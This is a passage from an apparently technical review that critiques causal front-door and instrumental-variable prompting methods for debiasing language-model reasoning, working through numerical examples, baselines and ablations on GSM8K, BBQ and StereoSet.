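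*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to choose between the standard and conditional formulas, and replaces full chains with short sketches. *Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard formula to stereotypes. In one example, a retiree and a high schooler were discussing risky behavior, and the model is asked which of them is a risk-taker. The correct answer is that one can't tell. Six of ten sampled chains led to the answer "the high schooler", but after clustering and correction, "can't answer" had a total of 0.8.

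Here is one of the larger gains from each method:

| Method | Model and task | Majority vote | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA-3, GSM8K | 82.4% | 88.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | LLaMA-3, HotpotQA (questions that combine several passages) | 36.3% | 47.8% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5, StrategyQA | 72.8% | 84.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, questions about age from the bias test BBQ | 50.5% | 99.0% |

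Some of the baselines look too weak. Li and colleagues report that majority voting with LLaMA-3.1 solved only 31% of GSM8K problems, compared with 38% for a single chain. Zhang and colleagues got 82% from voting with the previous version of that model. The adaptive method also scored lower than Causal Prompting on GSM8K with GPT-3.5 (81.5% compared with 84.2%).

### What the formula returns when the prompt has a direct path

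The criterion requires the prompt to affect the answer only through the chain. But a language model reads the prompt again when it answers, and experiments with hints have measured direct effects of the prompt on the answer. *CASE* (2026) uses such an effect as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

Suppose there are two equally common prompts and no confounder at all. The chain is good with probability 0.8 under prompt 1 and 0.3 under prompt 0. The probability of a correct answer is:

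| | Good chain | Bad chain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The model is correct with probability 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.84 under prompt 1 and 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.29 under prompt 0. The true effect is therefore 0.55. The front-door formula uses the averages in the bottom row and gives

(0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.4) − (0.3 · 0.7 + 0.7 · 0.4) = 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15.

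A simple comparison of the two prompts would have been right, and the correction introduced an error of 0.40. This error equals the direct effect, because prompt 1 adds 0.40 whichever chain the model has written.

Fulcher and colleagues show that, even with a direct path from the prompt to the answer, the same formula gives the part of the effect that runs through the chain. Prompt 1 makes a good chain 50 percentage points more likely, and a good chain adds 30 points of accuracy, so this part is 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.15. *Proximal Inference for Indirect and Intervening Effects in Population Interventions* (2025) notes that this interpretation needs a cross-world assumption that Pearl's original result does not. *Causal effects of intervening variables in settings with unmeasured confounding* (2023) avoids that assumption by interpreting the formula as the effect of a separate variable that carries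 the prompt's influence on the chain, such as a hint that the model sees only while it writes its chain.

None of this helps estimate the whole effect of the prompt. If the question contains information that is missing from the chain, the formula averages out its effect on the answer.

### Biases that appear in the chain

The other two conditions fail if U influences the chain as well as the answer. U would then confound the prompt with the chain and the chain with the answer, and holding the prompt fixed would not remove the confounding between the chain and the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they leave out the arrow from U to the chain to keep the graph simple. They argue that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong only in the last step.

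The graph assumes that U does not influence the chain of thought, which is hard to believe if U is the model's tendency to stereotype. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a question asks whether a Jewish or a Black receptionist stole merchandise, without giving any evidence. One of their sample chains, clearly influenced by this tendency, cites racist stereotypes and concludes that the Black receptionist must be responsible.

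### Averaging over other prompts

The bracket in the formula averages over prompts x′, weighting each by how common it is. For the merchant's question, this means pairing a chain about jewelry and gadgets with every other question anyone might ask, and finding how often the model then answers 125.

Zhang and colleagues instead keep the question and change only the worked examples in the prompt. They choose the examples most likely to help the model fix its chain of thought, so the result does not represent an average prompt. They also let the model rewrite the chain before it answers. They therefore estimate how the model answers after seeing corrections of similar mistakes, which differs from the effect of forcing that chain.

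The conditional and adaptive methods go further. Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues argue that the question is fixed, so the sum over questions can be left out. But that sum is what adjusts for U. Without it, and with a given passage e, the formula becomes

Σ P(m | x, e) · P(y | x, e, m) = P(y | x, e).

The right-hand side is the probability that the model gives answer y to this question with this passage. Majority voting estimates the same probability by counting answers. Averaging over passages afterwards adjusts for the passage but not for the hidden bias, so any improvement over voting must come from how these methods estimate the terms.

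### Measuring the prompt's effect directly

A more basic objection is that the prompt has no hidden confounder in the first place. The experimenter chooses it, and the model's biases do not influence that choice. The biases are stored in the weights, which stay the same in every run, and something that never varies cannot make two things vary together. For this model, therefore,

P(y | do(X = x)) = P(y | x),

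and anyone can estimate it by running the prompt many times.

In the merchant example, 18 of 40 runs gave 125, so the estimated probability that the prompt produces that answer is 45%, with a standard error of about 8 points. The algorithm's total of 0.755 is supposed to estimate the same probability, but it is almost four standard errors higher. Although the total led to the right answer, it is a poor estimate of the prompt's effect on this model.

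Once the whole prefix is fixed, the chain and the answer have no hidden confounder either. So if U is a fixed property of one model, two of the three front-door conditions hold, but there is no confounding left to correct.

### The answer an unbiased model would give

Defenders of these methods can reply that they want to know what a model without the bias would answer, not what this model does. On this view, the confounding is in the training text, where a writer's unstated beliefs influenced both the questions they wrote about and the answers they gave. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

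The front-door conditions then become claims about the people who wrote the training text. The question must have affected a writer's answer only through the reasoning they wrote down, and their hidden beliefs can have influenced that reasoning only through the choice of question. The model must also reproduce the probabilities in the training text, which is doubtful after it has been trained to follow instructions or solve problems, and the inner sum must cover the questions in that text. None of the four prompting papers tests these claims.

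Even if all these conditions held, the result might still be a prejudiced answer, because "unbiased" here describes only the estimate of a causal effect. If U were visible, one could calculate the same effect by weighting each belief by how common it is among all writers, as with the easy and hard questions. This breaks the link between a writer's beliefs and their choice of question, but the beliefs can still influence the answer. Suppose 70% of writers are prejudiced, and prejudiced writers always name the high schooler as the risk-taker. A perfect estimate of the effect would still give that answer a probability of at least 70%. Getting an answer without prejudice would require setting U to a particular value, which the front-door formula does not do.

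A more direct way to test for prejudice is to change the people's demographic attributes and see whether the model's answer changes. BBQ can be used for this because it contains pairs of scenarios that differ only in those attributes.

### Where the gains come from

The methods can still improve answers without the causal interpretation. Zhang and colleagues report that Causal Prompting beat majority voting at equal computing cost, even with up to 100 votes, so extra samples alone do not explain its gains. Their tests of the algorithm's parts suggest what does:

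| LLaMA-3 | GSM8K | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.0% | 62.8% |
| Eight random chains, equal weights | 84.5% | 56.7% |
| One chain per cluster, equal weights | 81.4% | 45.1% |
| Randomly chosen examples | 86.1% | 53.0% |
| Majority vote | 82.4% | 56.6% |

Removing the weights hurts performance most, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to losing the front-door estimate. But eight random chains with equal weights did better than one chain from each cluster with equal weights. A random draw includes common and rare kinds of reasoning roughly in proportion, while taking one chain per cluster gives a rare kind as many votes as a common one. The weights correct this by counting common answers more heavily, as majority voting also does.

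The choice of examples matters too. The method gives the model examples of mistakes similar to its own, with corrections, but the voting baseline gets no such examples. When the examples were chosen at random, the method's accuracy on algebra fell below that of voting. Giving the voting baseline the same examples would be an informative control.

A correction for a hidden confounder should also be valid for every question. Zhang and colleagues apply theirs only where the most common answer's share of the votes is below a threshold, and report results for the threshold that scored best on each dataset. Applying it to every question lowered accuracy sharply on language-understanding tasks. They explain that the wrong and corrected examples usually have opposite labels in these tasks, which leads the model to switch from right answers to wrong ones. This suggests the model is learning from the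 examples to change its answer.

The same explanation fits the results on stereotypes. Yang and colleagues build their example pairs from BBQ's correct answers, while the baseline prompts they describe include no examples. A model that sees several ambiguous questions whose correct answer is "can't answer" may simply learn to give that answer. On one half of StereoSet, another bias test, Qwen-3 scored 86 out of 100 on a measure that combines neutrality with choosing sensible text. When the researchers chose the examples at random, the score fell to 80, the same as majority voting.

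### Perturbations as instruments

An instrumental variable is another way to deal with a hidden confounder. It is a variable E that changes the cause X and so reveals the effect of X on Y. It has to meet three conditions:

- Relevance: E changes X.
- Independence: E shares no causes with Y.
- Exclusion: E affects Y only through X.

If the effect is the same for everyone, and E is either present or absent, it equals

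[ E(Y | E present) − E(Y | E absent) ] / [ E(X | E present) − E(X | E absent) ],

where E( ) stands for an average. For example, if a randomly sent reminder raises attendance at a class by 20 points and the pass rate by 5 points, attending raises the chance of passing by 25 points. This is only true if the reminder has no other influence on passing.

Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, use this idea to judge whether each part of a chain follows from the part before it. A model that rates its own reasoning tends to approve of it, and they treat this tendency as the hidden confounder. As the instrument, they use a deliberate error: they cut a chain partway, have the model write a continuation with a specified kind of mistake, and ask whether this or the original continuation is better. The faithfulness score is the share of comparisons in which the original is judged better. They multiply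 this score by the model's confidence that the chain leads to the correct answer, and choose the chain with the highest product.

Independence is easy to defend because the experimenter decides when to add an error. Relevance requires the error to damage the link between the steps. Exclusion is doubtful because the model may reject an altered continuation for its wrong answer, regardless of whether the steps follow from each other. In one example, the original continuation finds that a side of a triangle is √51, while the altered one uses the wrong side as the hypotenuse and gets 10. The model can also choose a chain with a weak link over a copy with an even weaker one.

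FACT-E also doesn't calculate the ratio above. It directly measures how an added error changes the model's preference, a randomized comparison that needs no instrument. Its practical strength is that it compares paired continuations. If the model favors its own writing equally in both, that bias cancels out, but if it favors one more than the other, the difference remains.

The full method chose correct answers more often than majority voting in some tests. With GPT-4o-mini, it got 86.6% right against 82.8% on 500 mathematics problems, but did worse on GSM8K, at 91.8% against 92.8%. The method combines the faithfulness score with the confidence score, so these results don't show how much the added errors contribute.

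Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier method, DeCoT, that uses reference passages as an instrument for the effect of the chain on the answer. The exclusion condition fails because the passage is still in the prompt when the model answers, so it can affect the answer directly. The front-door condition on direct paths fails for the same reason. Instruments are most useful when nobody can set the cause directly, as with attendance at a class. If an experimenter can edit a model's chain, they can measure its effect without an instrument.
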